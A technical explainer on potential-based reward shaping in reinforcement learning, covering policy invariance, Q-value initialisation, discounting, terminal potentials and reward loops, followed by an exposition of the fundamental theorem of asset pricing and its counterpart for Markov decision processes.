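Since potential-based shaping leaves the solution unchanged, any benefit must come from how the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) identifies the source of that benefit by comparing two agents that use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each move. The first agent receives the shaping reward and starts with a table Q₀, while the second receives no shaping reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

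After a move with task reward r, the first agent changes its estimate in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The second agent's table starts with the potentials included, so its estimates are higher by Φ(s′) for the next state and Φ(s) for the current state. Its error is therefore the same as the first agent's. The two tables initially differ by Φ(s), and by induction, equal corrections preserve that difference for as long as the agents have the same experiences.

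The agents also behave alike if they choose actions based on the differences between Q-values within a state, because Φ(s) shifts all of that state's Q-values equally. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include always taking the action with the highest Q-value, doing so with occasional random moves, and the "soft-max" rule, which gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability.

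For example, in the two-route task without its penalty, let Φ be the best return from each state, so Φ(A) = 5, Φ(B) = 6, Φ(D) = 5 and Φ(G) = 0. The shaped agent's Q-values start at zero, and the unshaped agent's start at these potentials. After each move, both agents correct half of their error.

| First attempt | Error for both agents | Shaped agent's new estimate | Initialised agent's new estimate |
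|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A→D | −1 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

After trying each first move once, both agents rank B above D without having reached the goal. An agent that started with zeros and had no shaping would rate both moves at −0.5.

Potential-based shaping therefore helps in the same way as a good first guess of each state's value. The best guess is the true value, as in this example. Parr notes that value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates all the values of a known task, would then converge in a single round. A designer who knew these values would not need to learn them, so in practice Φ is an estimate. For a grid in which each step costs 1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

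A poorly chosen potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial Q-values are too low, the time it takes to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, initial values that are too high keep this growth polynomial, because the actions the agent tries turn out worse than estimated and it switches to others. A potential that is too low can therefore slow learning more than one that is too high, although neither changes the optimal policy.

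Wiewiora concluded that a designer with a finite table of states should set the initial values instead of adding shaping rewards. The equivalence is less exact when a neural network replaces the table, because correcting one estimate also shifts others. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments with neural networks in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning. In theory, such a constant shifts every policy's return equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

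### Potentials that depend on actions or time

A teacher often knows which action is good but not how good each state is. A later extension therefore defines potentials for pairs of states and actions:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum still telescopes, but the shift in the Q-value is now Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. In the two-route task, an action potential of 2 for going to B and 0 for every other action would lower the value of going to B from 5 to 3 and leave going to D at 4, the same reversal that the penalty caused. An action potential is safe only if the agent corrects for this shift by choosing the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

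Potentials can also change during learning, for instance when a program updates its estimate of each state's value. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that policy invariance survives if each potential in the difference is the one in force when the agent visited that state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times of arrival at s and s′. Each step subtracts the potential that was added on arrival at the current state, so everything cancels except the potential at the start. Devlin and Kudenko tested agents with random potentials that never converged, to show that the potential need not converge before the agent does. With several agents, shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no single agent gains by deviating, but it may change which equilibrium the group reaches.

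Safe shaping can give a positive total reward for a loop if the potentials change over time. Suppose Φ(A) rises from 0 to 3 while the agent makes a lap from A. Without discounting, the shaping rewards F on that lap total 3. Over any number of laps, the total is the latest potential of A minus the first, so if the potentials always stay between 0 and 10, the agent can't earn more than 10 by circling. If the goal's potential is fixed at zero, the agent loses whatever it gained from circling by the time it reaches the goal. The sum around a single loop is therefore not a reliable test of whether shaping is safe when the shaping reward changes over time.

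Wiewiora's equivalence also fails, because a table filled in at the start can't reflect later changes in Φ. Many systems store past moves and learn from them again. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that the terms no longer cancel if such a system updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential for the state it left. Recomputing both potentials with the current Φ restores the potential-based form.

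The same review describes methods that make the shaping reward depend on the agent's whole history. One of them, Generalized Reward Matching, lets the designer add any bonus but deducts it by the end of the episode. With discounting, a bonus of 1 is matched k steps later by a deduction of 1/γᵏ, so the pair has a present value of zero, like a loan repaid with interest. The bonuses and deductions therefore add the same discounted total to every policy's return, provided that each deduction depends only on bonuses already given.

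### Turning arbitrary advice into potentials

Some kinds of advice are still awkward to express as potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and assigns both state-action pairs a potential of 1. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent then repeats it, the undiscounted shaping reward for the transition is 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't encourage the action.

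Harutyunyan and colleagues let the expert specify any reward as advice and had the program find the potential. The agent learns a second table, Φ(s, a), in the same way as its Q-values, but with the negative of the advice as the reward. Successive versions of this table serve as a potential over states and actions that changes during learning. Once the table has settled, the shaping reward equals the expert's advice on average. In the 20 by 20 grid where the naive bonus for moving right or down had trapped the agent, an agent using the new method learned faster than one without advice. They also argued that the method was policy-invariant without any correction to the agent's choices, as long as Φ started at zero.

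Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in this argument. Harutyunyan, the first author of the original paper, was among them. The original proof subtracts the initial potential Φ₀ from the Q-values, which is right only for the first state and action the agent encounters. At any later time t, the shift is the current potential:

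Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

Starting Φ at zero therefore doesn't remove the shift. Devlin and Kudenko's version avoids the problem because its potentials depend only on the state, so the shift is the same for all actions at any given time.

The corrected formula also shows what the uncorrected method optimises. Once Φ has settled for a given policy, −Φ(s, a) is the total discounted advice the agent can expect from that point on, so subtracting Φ from Q adds the full value of the advice. The result is the Q-value for R plus the advice. The agent would have learned the same Q-value if the expert's bonus had been added directly to the task reward, so converting the advice into potentials removes none of the danger.

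Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a 2 by 2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a discount factor of 0.3 and a bad expert who gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, reaching it earns 1, while stepping away and back forever earns 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10, in advice alone. The advice therefore creates a positive reward cycle worth more than reaching the goal, even under heavy discounting. Over 50 runs, the original method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration didn't help. An agent that added Φₜ(s, a) back when choosing actions found the optimal policy.

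The error had not shown up in the 20 by 20 grid, although the advice there also rewarded loops. That advice mostly pointed the right way, and the potential may still have been changing when the 100 episodes ended. Behboudian and colleagues obtained the same speed-up when they repeated the experiment.

In the small grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly with a good expert's advice than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative for the recommended actions. The agent adds the latest Φ when it chooses an action, but the Q-values it has learned so far reflect earlier, less negative values of Φ. The correction is therefore too large, and it discourages the actions the expert recommends.

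Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy invariant explicit shaping, which keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from R alone and keeps the advice in a separate table. It chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by an equal amount after each episode until it reaches 0. A loop in the advice can attract the agent only while ξ is above zero. The method found the optimal policy in the small grid despite the bad expert, and good advice sped up learning in both the small and larger grids and in a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

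These results depended on how fast ξ fell. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues phased the advice out over about 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, after trying several values for each. A designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice can't choose these values in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this as the method's weakness, since a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice or drop good advice too soon.

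## What happens to the cycle condition when future reward is discounted?

With discounting, the cycle sum no longer reliably shows whether shaping is safe, because a loop with a positive sum can be harmless and a loop that sums to zero can change the best policy. The one-way price condition, which excludes every positive cycle in the undiscounted case, excludes nothing once γ is below 1. The exact condition still applies, but checking it means comparing paths of equal length instead of adding up loops.

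### A positive cycle that does no harm

Suppose Φ is −10 in every state and γ is 0.99. Potential-based shaping then pays the same amount on every move:

F = 0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = 0.1

The shaping reward F is 0.1 on every step, so F alone sums to a positive number around every loop (0.3 for a loop of three steps), and the agent can repeat the loop forever. An agent that never visits the same state twice also earns 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping reward on every infinite path totals exactly 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one path to another.

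Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the shaping reward into two parts to show where such sums come from:

F(s, s′) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

Only the first part cancels around a loop, so the cycle sum of F is −(1 − γ) times the sum of the potentials around the loop. This is positive whenever those potentials are negative, as they are when designers set Φ to minus the distance to the goal, which they often do.

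Their experiments compare this kind of loop with a harmful one. An agent has to cross a 9 by 9 grid through the only opening in a wall, and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Stepping forward, turning round, stepping back and turning round again makes a loop of six actions. Near the start, potential-based shaping gives this loop a discounted reward of about 0.06. A naive bonus, which rewards increases in potential but doesn't penalize decreases, gives up to 0.12.

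Both sums are positive, but only the naive bonus makes the loop worth more than bumping into a wall. An agent that spends six actions at the start bumping into a wall also gets 0.06 from potential-based shaping, but nothing from the naive bonus. Repeating the loop forever under the naive bonus earns about 2.0, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 20 agents with the naive bonus, ten on this grid and ten on a version with lava in place of the wall, and none learned the task. With the same distances in potential-based form, all ten agents learned to cross the wall grid, and seven of ten the lava grid.

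### A zero cycle sum that is not safe

A designer might leave out the discount factor and use F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Language models that write reward functions can also leave it out. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that its generated rewards don't enforce the discount correction and so aren't guaranteed policy invariance.

Without the discount factor, F sums to zero around every loop. Suppose Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2, and the agent can either stay at A or step to B, from which it must return. Stepping back and forth earns 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on, with a discounted total of

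2 − 2γ + 2γ² − … = 2/(1 + γ),

or about 1.005 when γ = 0.99. Staying at A earns 0. If the task itself pays 0.01 for each step the agent stays at A, staying forever is worth 1 and is the best policy. An agent that learns from R + F goes back and forth instead.

With the discount factor included, the step to B gives a reward of 1.98 and the step back gives −2. The second reward comes one step later, so its present value is −1.98, and the two cancel. In this safe version, the undiscounted sum of rewards around the cycle is −0.02, not zero.

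Interest explains the difference. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of 1/0.99 − 1, or about 1.01 per cent per step. Potential-based shaping acts as a series of one-step loans at this rate: the agent receives 1.98 when it arrives at B and repays 2 when it leaves. If the shaping reward omits γ, each loan is interest-free, which is worth 0.02 to the agent. With one such loan every second step, the total discounted gain is 0.02/(1 − 0.99²), or about 1.005. When Φ is −10, the agent lends 9.9 at each step and gets back 10 at the next, so the payments of 0.1 are interest.

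More generally, leaving out the discount factor adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the safe shaping reward on each move. Over an infinite path, these additions form a weighted average of the potentials the agent visits, with more weight on earlier states. The agent therefore has an incentive to stay where the potential is high, which usually means near the goal but not at it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reached a related conclusion by writing the search for the best policy as a linear program. The shaping terms reduce to a constant when the formula includes γ, but when it doesn't, a designer who wants to preserve the best policy has to fit F to the environment's transition probabilities.

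### Why the one-way condition becomes empty

With discounting, the one-way condition on each move, F(s, s′) ≤ Φ(s′) − Φ(s), becomes

F(s, s′) ≤ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For γ below 1, every bounded F satisfies this for some bounded Φ. To prove it, let V(s) be the highest discounted total of F that the agent can collect from s, ignoring the task reward. This total is finite because F is bounded and γ is below 1. One option at s is to move to s′ and collect the best total from there, so

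V(s) ≥ F(s, s′) + γV(s′).

Setting Φ = −V and rearranging gives the inequality. Without discounting, the proof fails when F has a positive cycle because V is then infinite. Discounting makes V finite even for a shaping reward that traps the agent.

The three-state loop with bonuses of 2 on A→B and B→C shows how little the condition now means. With γ = 0.99, one lap pays 2 + 1.98 = 3.98, and circling forever pays 3.98/(1 − 0.99³), or about 134.0. The construction gives these potentials:

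| State | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ = −V | −134.0 | −133.3 | −132.7 | 0 |

With these potentials, the slack, now γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − F(s, s′), is zero on all three moves of the loop and 132.7 on the exit C→G. In effect, the bonuses are safe shaping plus a penalty of 132.7 for leaving the loop. Under R + F, the direct route to the goal returns 10.8 and circling forever returns 34.0, so the agent never leaves.

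A theorem from optimisation leads to the same conclusion. *An Accelerated Newton-Dinkelbach Method and its Application to Two Variables Per Inequality Systems* (2020) considers tasks with known transitions in which each move has its own discount factor of at most 1. In shaping notation, suitable potentials exist unless some loop has both a positive cycle sum of F and discount factors that multiply to exactly 1. If every move has a factor below 1, there is no such loop. A discounted loop only sets an upper limit on the potential. At A, that limit is −3.98/(1 − 0.99³), or −134.0 again.

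In finance, an asset that pays a fixed amount forever is not an arbitrage, because the buyer has to pay for it. At a discount factor of 0.99, a payment of 0.1 per step is worth 10. State A likewise has a price under F, which is −Φ(A) = 134.0. A lap brings the agent back to A after three steps, but being at A three steps from now is worth only 0.99³ × 134.0 = 130.0 today, and the difference is the 3.98 that the lap pays. Because the agent ends the lap with a less valuable asset, the lap isn't a closed cycle of trades.

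### Comparing paths of equal length

To recover a useful condition, we can label each state with the time at which the agent visits it, so that A at time 0 and A at time 3 become different nodes. A move from s to s′ at time t then has a present value of γᵗF(s, s′), and the labelled state (s, t) has a potential of γᵗΦ(s). Multiplying the formula for potential-based shaping by γᵗ gives

γᵗF(s, s′) = γᵗ⁺¹Φ(s′) − γᵗΦ(s),

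which is an ordinary undiscounted potential difference on the labelled network.

The undiscounted theorems therefore apply to this network. Since time only moves forward, the network has no directed cycles, which is another way to see why the one-way condition is empty. But the exact condition also covers cycles that follow one path forwards and return along another against the arrows. The two paths must start at the same state and time and end at the same state and time, so they have the same number of steps. This gives the condition that survives discounting:

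Any two paths with the same start, the same end and the same length have the same discounted total of F.

Potential-based shaping always satisfies it, because the total on an n-step path from s to u is γⁿΦ(u) − Φ(s), whatever happens in between. For the converse, we fix a starting state s₀ and let Ψ(s, t) be the discounted total on any t-step path from s₀ to s. The condition ensures that all such paths give the same answer. Making one more move, to s′, adds γᵗF(s, s′), so

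Ψ(s′, t + 1) = Ψ(s, t) + γᵗF(s, s′).

Dividing by γᵗ and writing Φₜ(s) for Ψ(s, t)/γᵗ gives F(s, s′) = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). This is potential-based shaping with a potential that may change over time, the form that Devlin and Kudenko studied.

The condition gives the right answer in each of the examples:

- When every move pays 0.1, all paths of the same length have the same total, so the shaping passes.
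- When the designer leaves out γ, staying at A for two steps earns 0, while going to B and back earns 2 − 1.98 = 0.02. The shaping fails.
- In the three-state loop, we can treat the end of the task as waiting at G for no reward. Exiting at the first opportunity and waiting for three steps earns 3.98 in bonuses. Making one lap and then exiting also takes six steps but earns 7.84, so the shaping fails.

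Currency traders make the same kind of comparison. A trader can keep dollars in a bank for a year, or change them into euros, earn euro interest and change them back at a rate agreed today. Both plans start and end with dollars on the same dates. If the trader can borrow freely and trade at no cost, any difference in the final amounts is an arbitrage.

### Conservative rewards

*Calculus on MDPs* calls a reward that satisfies the equal-length condition "finitely conservative". It calls a reward "conservative" if all infinite paths from the same state have the same discounted total. If every state has a successor, a conservative reward is also finitely conservative, because we can attach the same infinite continuation to two finite paths with the same start, end and length, and then subtract its contribution from both totals.

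The converse can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent starts at 0 on the integer line, chooses left or right, and then keeps moving in that direction. Two different paths never share both a start and an end, so every reward is finitely conservative. But if each step to the right earns 1, each step to the left earns 0, and γ = 0.99, then the discounted return is 100 for going right and 0 for going left.

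This reward has a potential, but the potential is unbounded. If Φ(0) = 0, the potential n steps to the right is 100(1/γⁿ − 1). Discounted back to the start, this is 100(1 − γⁿ), which approaches 100 rather than 0 as n grows. Setting Φ(0) = −100 would make the potential constant on the right, but it would then fall without limit on the left. By Proposition 2 of Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, a reward is conservative if and only if it is potential-based with a bounded potential.

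There is a similar difficulty with potentials that change over time. When every move pays 0.1, defining Ψ as zero at the start gives Φₜ = −10 + 10/γᵗ, which grows forever, although a constant potential of −10 gives the same rewards. Proposition 10 of the same paper shows how to find the constant version if the agent can wait at s₀ and can reach every other state from there. Waiting must satisfy F(s₀, s₀) = γΦ(s₀) − Φ(s₀), so

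Φ(s₀) = −F(s₀, s₀)/(1 − γ),

which is −0.1/0.01 = −10 in this example. Waiting also makes paths of different lengths comparable, because the agent can delay its departure on the shorter one. If the number of states is finite, a potential that doesn't change over time is automatically bounded. In such tasks, the equal-length condition is therefore enough for safe shaping.

A designer may need to check only pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end, which Jenner and colleagues call "diamonds". If any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves to a common state, then F is conservative when the two paths of every diamond have equal discounted totals. The example with states A and B meets this condition on moves, but the paths A→A→A and A→B→A have different discounted totals because the discount factor is missing from F.

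### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Grześ shows that when an episode ends after N steps, the shaped return equals the original return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential and s_N is the last state. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, but γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where and when the episode ends. On an infinite path, the discounted potential approaches zero if Φ is bounded.

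In his example, the agent starts in a state with potential 0 and can move straight to either of two goals. The table uses γ = 0.99.

| Goal | Task reward R | Potential | R + F | R + F with the potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109.9 | 100 |

The agent should choose the second goal, but the shaping makes it choose the first. Grześ calculates that this happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10. In terms of loans, the agent borrows 990 on its last step and never has to repay it. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero prevents this.

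He had earlier suggested a different remedy, giving no shaping reward on the final move. This doesn't work, because the states just before the two goals might have potentials of 1,000 and 10. The agent would receive the loan one step earlier and still not repay it.

Without discounting, the goals can share any constant potential C, since every policy that finishes gets the same extra amount. With discounting, this amount is γᴺC in an episode of N steps, which favours finishing early if C is positive and late if C is negative. The potential must also be zero at any state where a time limit cuts an episode short, though the same state can have its usual potential in episodes that continue beyond it.

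When several agents learn together, a non-zero terminal potential can create a new Nash equilibrium. Grześ shows this with a game in which two agents make two moves and finish with a reward of 10, 9 or −10. Without the potential, no equilibrium leads to −10, but a large enough potential on that final state creates one that does.

In a task that rewards only reaching the goal, zero terminal potentials give every episode that misses the goal the same return, whether the agent ended one step away or on the far side of the map. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero terminal potentials. This has a stronger effect on learning speed but loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

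The other drawback appeared in the lava grid. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials were negative before the end of an episode and zero at the end, so stepping into lava earned a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, that step earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Dying and reaching the goal earn the same total discounted shaping reward over a whole episode, so lava is never the best choice, but agents had to learn this. With a view of 7 by 7 squares, they died in 53 per cent of episodes during the first 500,000 training steps, compared with 23 per cent without shaping and 29 per cent with a potential based on the shortest path round the lava.

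### How adding a constant changes learning

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state doesn't change the best policy in an endless task or when every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. It does change the reward on each step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, write the shifted potential as

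Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1),

which adds exactly b to every shaping reward except on moves into terminal states.

Such a shift can reverse the sign of a shaping reward. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent's current state has potential 10. A move that raises the potential by 0.05 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 10.05 − 10 ≈ −0.05, so the agent loses reward for making progress. If the current potential is −10, a move that lowers it by 0.05 earns about +0.05. The sign is wrong for any rise from 10, or fall from −10, that is smaller than about 0.10.

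The sign of F matters early in training because the agent compares its first rewards with its initial Q-values. If all Q-values start at Q₀ and the task pays r on an ordinary step, the first update raises an action's value only if r + F exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Müller and Kudenko therefore add b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to F, so that an action's value rises when the original F is positive and falls when it is negative.

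They first tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95 and initial Q-values of −1, 0 or 1. The potential depended on the distance to the goal and grew exponentially, so the smallest improvement with the correct sign was the same everywhere. When only the goal gave a reward, agents reached the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps only if b matched the initial Q-values.

The results were less consistent when every step gave a reward of −1. The matching b was then about 1, which lowered the potential by about 20. Since terminal potentials stay at zero, ending an episode brought a large positive shaping reward, even when the episode ended only because it reached the 250-step limit. Some runs learned quickly, while others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time and never learned the task.

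Müller and Kudenko also trained neural networks on two standard control problems, with ten runs for each setting. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Agents shaped with b at or below zero learned faster and reached a better policy than agents without shaping, while agents with a positive b scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 for each step until an underpowered car reaches the top of a hill. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the penalty per step, gave the best policies. Unlike the runs on the grid, these runs did not get stuck at the time limit.

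In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal. They limit the effect on the final step by keeping the potential between 0 and 0.9 in non-terminal states and setting it to 0 in terminal states. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the total reward for the final move is still positive after shaping subtracts the previous state's potential.

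Shifting the potential doesn't prevent every loop that appears in training. On the wall grid with a smaller view of 5 by 5 squares, three of ten agents with the shortest-path potential went in circles and never learned. Their failed episodes had a higher undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14), which suggested that the cause was the reward of up to about 0.01 per step for standing still far from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, which turned this reward into a penalty over most of the grid. Two of ten agents still failed, whereas all ten agents without shaping learned. With so few runs, the difference between two and three failures means little, but the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that an agent with a small view may have trouble estimating values that depend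 on its position in the whole grid, or that the training software's rescaling of rewards may be the cause, but they tested neither idea.

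## Does the fundamental theorem of asset pricing carry over when transitions are random?

When transitions are random, consistent prices are still linked to the absence of profit, but the best-known part of the theorem, the risk-neutral measure, does not carry over. If an action can lead to several next states, the agent no longer controls which loops it follows, and a loop with a positive sum may be only luck. Profit is therefore measured by a policy's gain, its long-run average reward per step. Without discounting, the states have consistent prices exactly when no policy has a positive gain. The financial theorem excludes something narrower, profit without risk.

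### The theorem for one period

Suppose a market opens today and again tomorrow, with finitely many possible outcomes tomorrow. Each asset has a known price today and a known payoff in each outcome. One asset is cash, which earns no interest. Traders can hold any amount of each asset, including a negative amount. A negative amount of cash is a loan, and a negative amount of a stock is a short sale, in which the trader borrows the stock, sells it today and buys it back tomorrow.

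In this market, an arbitrage is a portfolio that costs nothing today, loses nothing in any outcome and makes a profit in at least one. A risk-neutral measure gives every outcome a positive probability, chosen so that each asset's price equals its expected payoff. If cash earned interest, the payoff would have to be discounted first. The theorem is that the market has no arbitrage exactly when a risk-neutral measure exists. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, a history of the result, credits this finite version to Harrison and Pliska in 1981 and traces the idea back to earlier work on betting.

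Take a stock that costs 10 today and pays either 12 or 9 tomorrow. If q is the risk-neutral probability of 12, then

12q + 9(1 − q) = 10,

so q = 1/3. Both outcomes have positive probability, so there is no arbitrage. A trader who borrows 10 to buy the stock gains 2 or loses 1, and a trader who sells it short loses 2 or gains 1.

This calculation did not use the real probability that the stock price becomes 12. If that probability is 1/2, the stock gains 0.5 on average, but a buyer can still lose money. The risk-neutral measure only has to be "equivalent" to the real one, meaning that they agree on which events are certain and which are impossible (Lorig, 2026, *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives*).

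Risk-neutral probabilities can also price other assets, such as an option to buy the stock for 10 tomorrow. The option is worth 2 if the stock pays 12 and nothing if it pays 9, so its risk-neutral price is 2/3. With even odds, its expected payoff is 1, but a price of 1 would create an arbitrage. A trader could sell the option for 1, borrow 6 and buy two thirds of a share, at a net cost of 2/3. After repaying the loan, the trader would have 2 or 0, exactly what is owed on the option, and would keep a profit of 1/3 in both outcomes. Schachermayer, in *The Notion of Arbitrage and Free Lunch in Mathematical Finance*, works through a similar case in which a stock priced at 1 pays 2 or 1/2 with even odds, so it gains 0.25 on average although the market has no arbitrage.

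### A proof with a separating plane

One direction of the theorem is that if a risk-neutral measure exists, there is no arbitrage. The proof is short. Any portfolio that costs nothing has an expected payoff of zero under that measure. An arbitrage would cost nothing but have a positive expected payoff, because it never loses, it gains in at least one outcome, and every outcome has positive probability.

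Conversely, suppose there is no arbitrage. Zhang and Yang (2024) use the following argument in *Robust asset pricing and superhedging duality under model uncertainty*.

1. Write the profit of each portfolio that costs nothing as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. Let U be the set of all such lists. Since traders can combine, enlarge and reverse their positions, U is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through zero. In the stock example, it is the line of all multiples of (2, −1).
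2. Let D be the set of lists whose entries are zero or more and add up to 1. A list in both U and D would be an arbitrage, so the two sets don't meet.
3. Both sets are convex and closed, and D is also bounded, so a flat boundary separates them. In algebra, there is a weight for each outcome such that the weighted sum of any list in U is below that of any list in D, with a gap between them.
4. If some list in U had a non-zero weighted sum, a large enough multiple of it, positive or negative, would cross the boundary. Every list in U therefore has a weighted sum of zero, and every list in D has a positive one.
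5. D contains the list with 1 for a given outcome and 0 for all the others, so the weight of that outcome is positive. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities under which every asset has an expected profit of zero.

In the stock example, the weights must satisfy 2 × (weight of 12) = 1 × (weight of 9), so the probabilities are 1/3 for 12 and 2/3 for 9.

Farkas's lemma expresses the same separation argument as linear inequalities. It pairs two systems of inequalities and guarantees that exactly one has a solution. The lecture notes *A more general one period model* derive the theorem from the lemma, with an extra step to ensure that every outcome gets a positive probability. They include the real probabilities in the equations, so that each risk-neutral probability is proportional to the sum of the real probability and a nonnegative number.

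The one-period theorem extends to markets with several trading dates. Zhang and Yang apply it at each point of a tree of outcomes and multiply the probabilities along each branch. Under the resulting measure, every asset's price is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value.

### The law of one price is weaker

Under the law of one price, two assets with identical payoffs must have the same price (*Reciprocity as the foundation of Financial Economics*, 2013). If traders can reverse every trade, any violation is an arbitrage, because they can buy the cheaper asset and sell the more expensive one. But a market can obey the law and still have an arbitrage. *No-Arbitrage Prices of Cash Flows and Forward Contracts as Choquet Representations* (2015) notes that in random models the law is generally weaker than the no-arbitrage condition.

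Suppose the stock still costs 10 but now pays 12 or 11. No two different combinations of stock and cash have the same payoffs in both outcomes, so the law of one price holds automatically, but a trader who borrows 10 to buy the stock gains at least 1. The pricing equation 12q + 11(1 − q) = 10 still has a solution, but it puts a weight of q = −1 on the payoff of 12 and a weight of 2 on the payoff of 11. The law of one price guarantees that some set of weights reproduces all the prices, and the absence of arbitrage guarantees that there is such a set in which every weight is positive.

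### Trading costs and real probabilities

*The fundamental theorem of asset pricing under proportional transaction costs*, also by Schachermayer, covers markets with trading costs in which the quoted rates between assets change randomly over time. A consistent price process gives each asset a price at every date and in every outcome. As before, no quoted rate may be better than the ratio of the two assets' prices, but each price must now also equal the average of its possible next values. The theorem also requires this ratio to lie strictly between the buying and selling rates wherever these differ. Such prices exist exactly when the market would still have no arbitrage after some small narrowing of the gaps between those rates.

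The average in this definition uses the real probabilities, because the prices themselves absorb the risk adjustment. With the original stock and even odds, consistent prices in some unit of account are:

| Asset | Today | If the stock pays 12 | If the stock pays 9 | Average tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Stock | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The stock is worth 12 units of cash in the first outcome and 9 in the second. Multiplying each real probability by the price of cash in that outcome gives the risk-neutral probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3. A trader can therefore adjust either the probabilities or the prices. Adjusting the prices is closer to a learning task, where we also have to average potentials over the real probabilities of the next state.

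### Potentials and the best possible gain

Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s. It can come from F, R or R + F. The reward counterpart of the theorem is:

No policy has a positive gain from any starting state exactly when some potential Φ satisfies

r(s, a) ≤ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for every state s and action a, where E averages over the possible next states. As before, we assume finitely many states and actions and no discounting. If each action has one known result, this is the one-way price condition.

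The theorem follows from a standard linear program for finding the highest gain. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) traces it to Manne in 1960. The unknowns are the frequencies μ(s, a), the fraction of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. They can't be negative, they add up to 1, and they must balance, which means that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it:

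Σₐ μ(s′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a) for every s′,

where P is the transition probability and the sum on the right covers all states s and actions a. The program maximises the average reward, Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a).

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose best value is the same. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the dual here as finding the smallest number ρ for which some function V satisfies

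ρ + V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

for every state and action. The smallest ρ is the highest gain. If it is zero or less, then ρ = 0 also satisfies the inequalities, and setting Φ = −V turns them into the condition on potentials.

We can also prove the theorem directly. If Φ exists, we can add up the inequality over n steps of any policy. The intermediate potentials cancel in expectation, so the expected total reward is at most E[Φ(sₙ)] − Φ(s₀). For any n, this is at most the difference between the highest and lowest potentials. Dividing by n and letting n grow shows that the gain is zero or less.

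Now suppose no Φ exists. By Farkas's lemma, we can multiply the inequalities by nonnegative weights μ(s, a) and add them so that the potentials cancel and the total reward is positive. The potentials cancel only if the weights balance, so dividing the weights by their sum gives a set of frequencies. These describe a policy that, in state s, takes each action a in proportion to μ(s, a). If we draw the starting state from the same frequencies, every later state has the same distribution, and the expected reward per step is positive. The policy therefore has a positive gain from at least one starting state.

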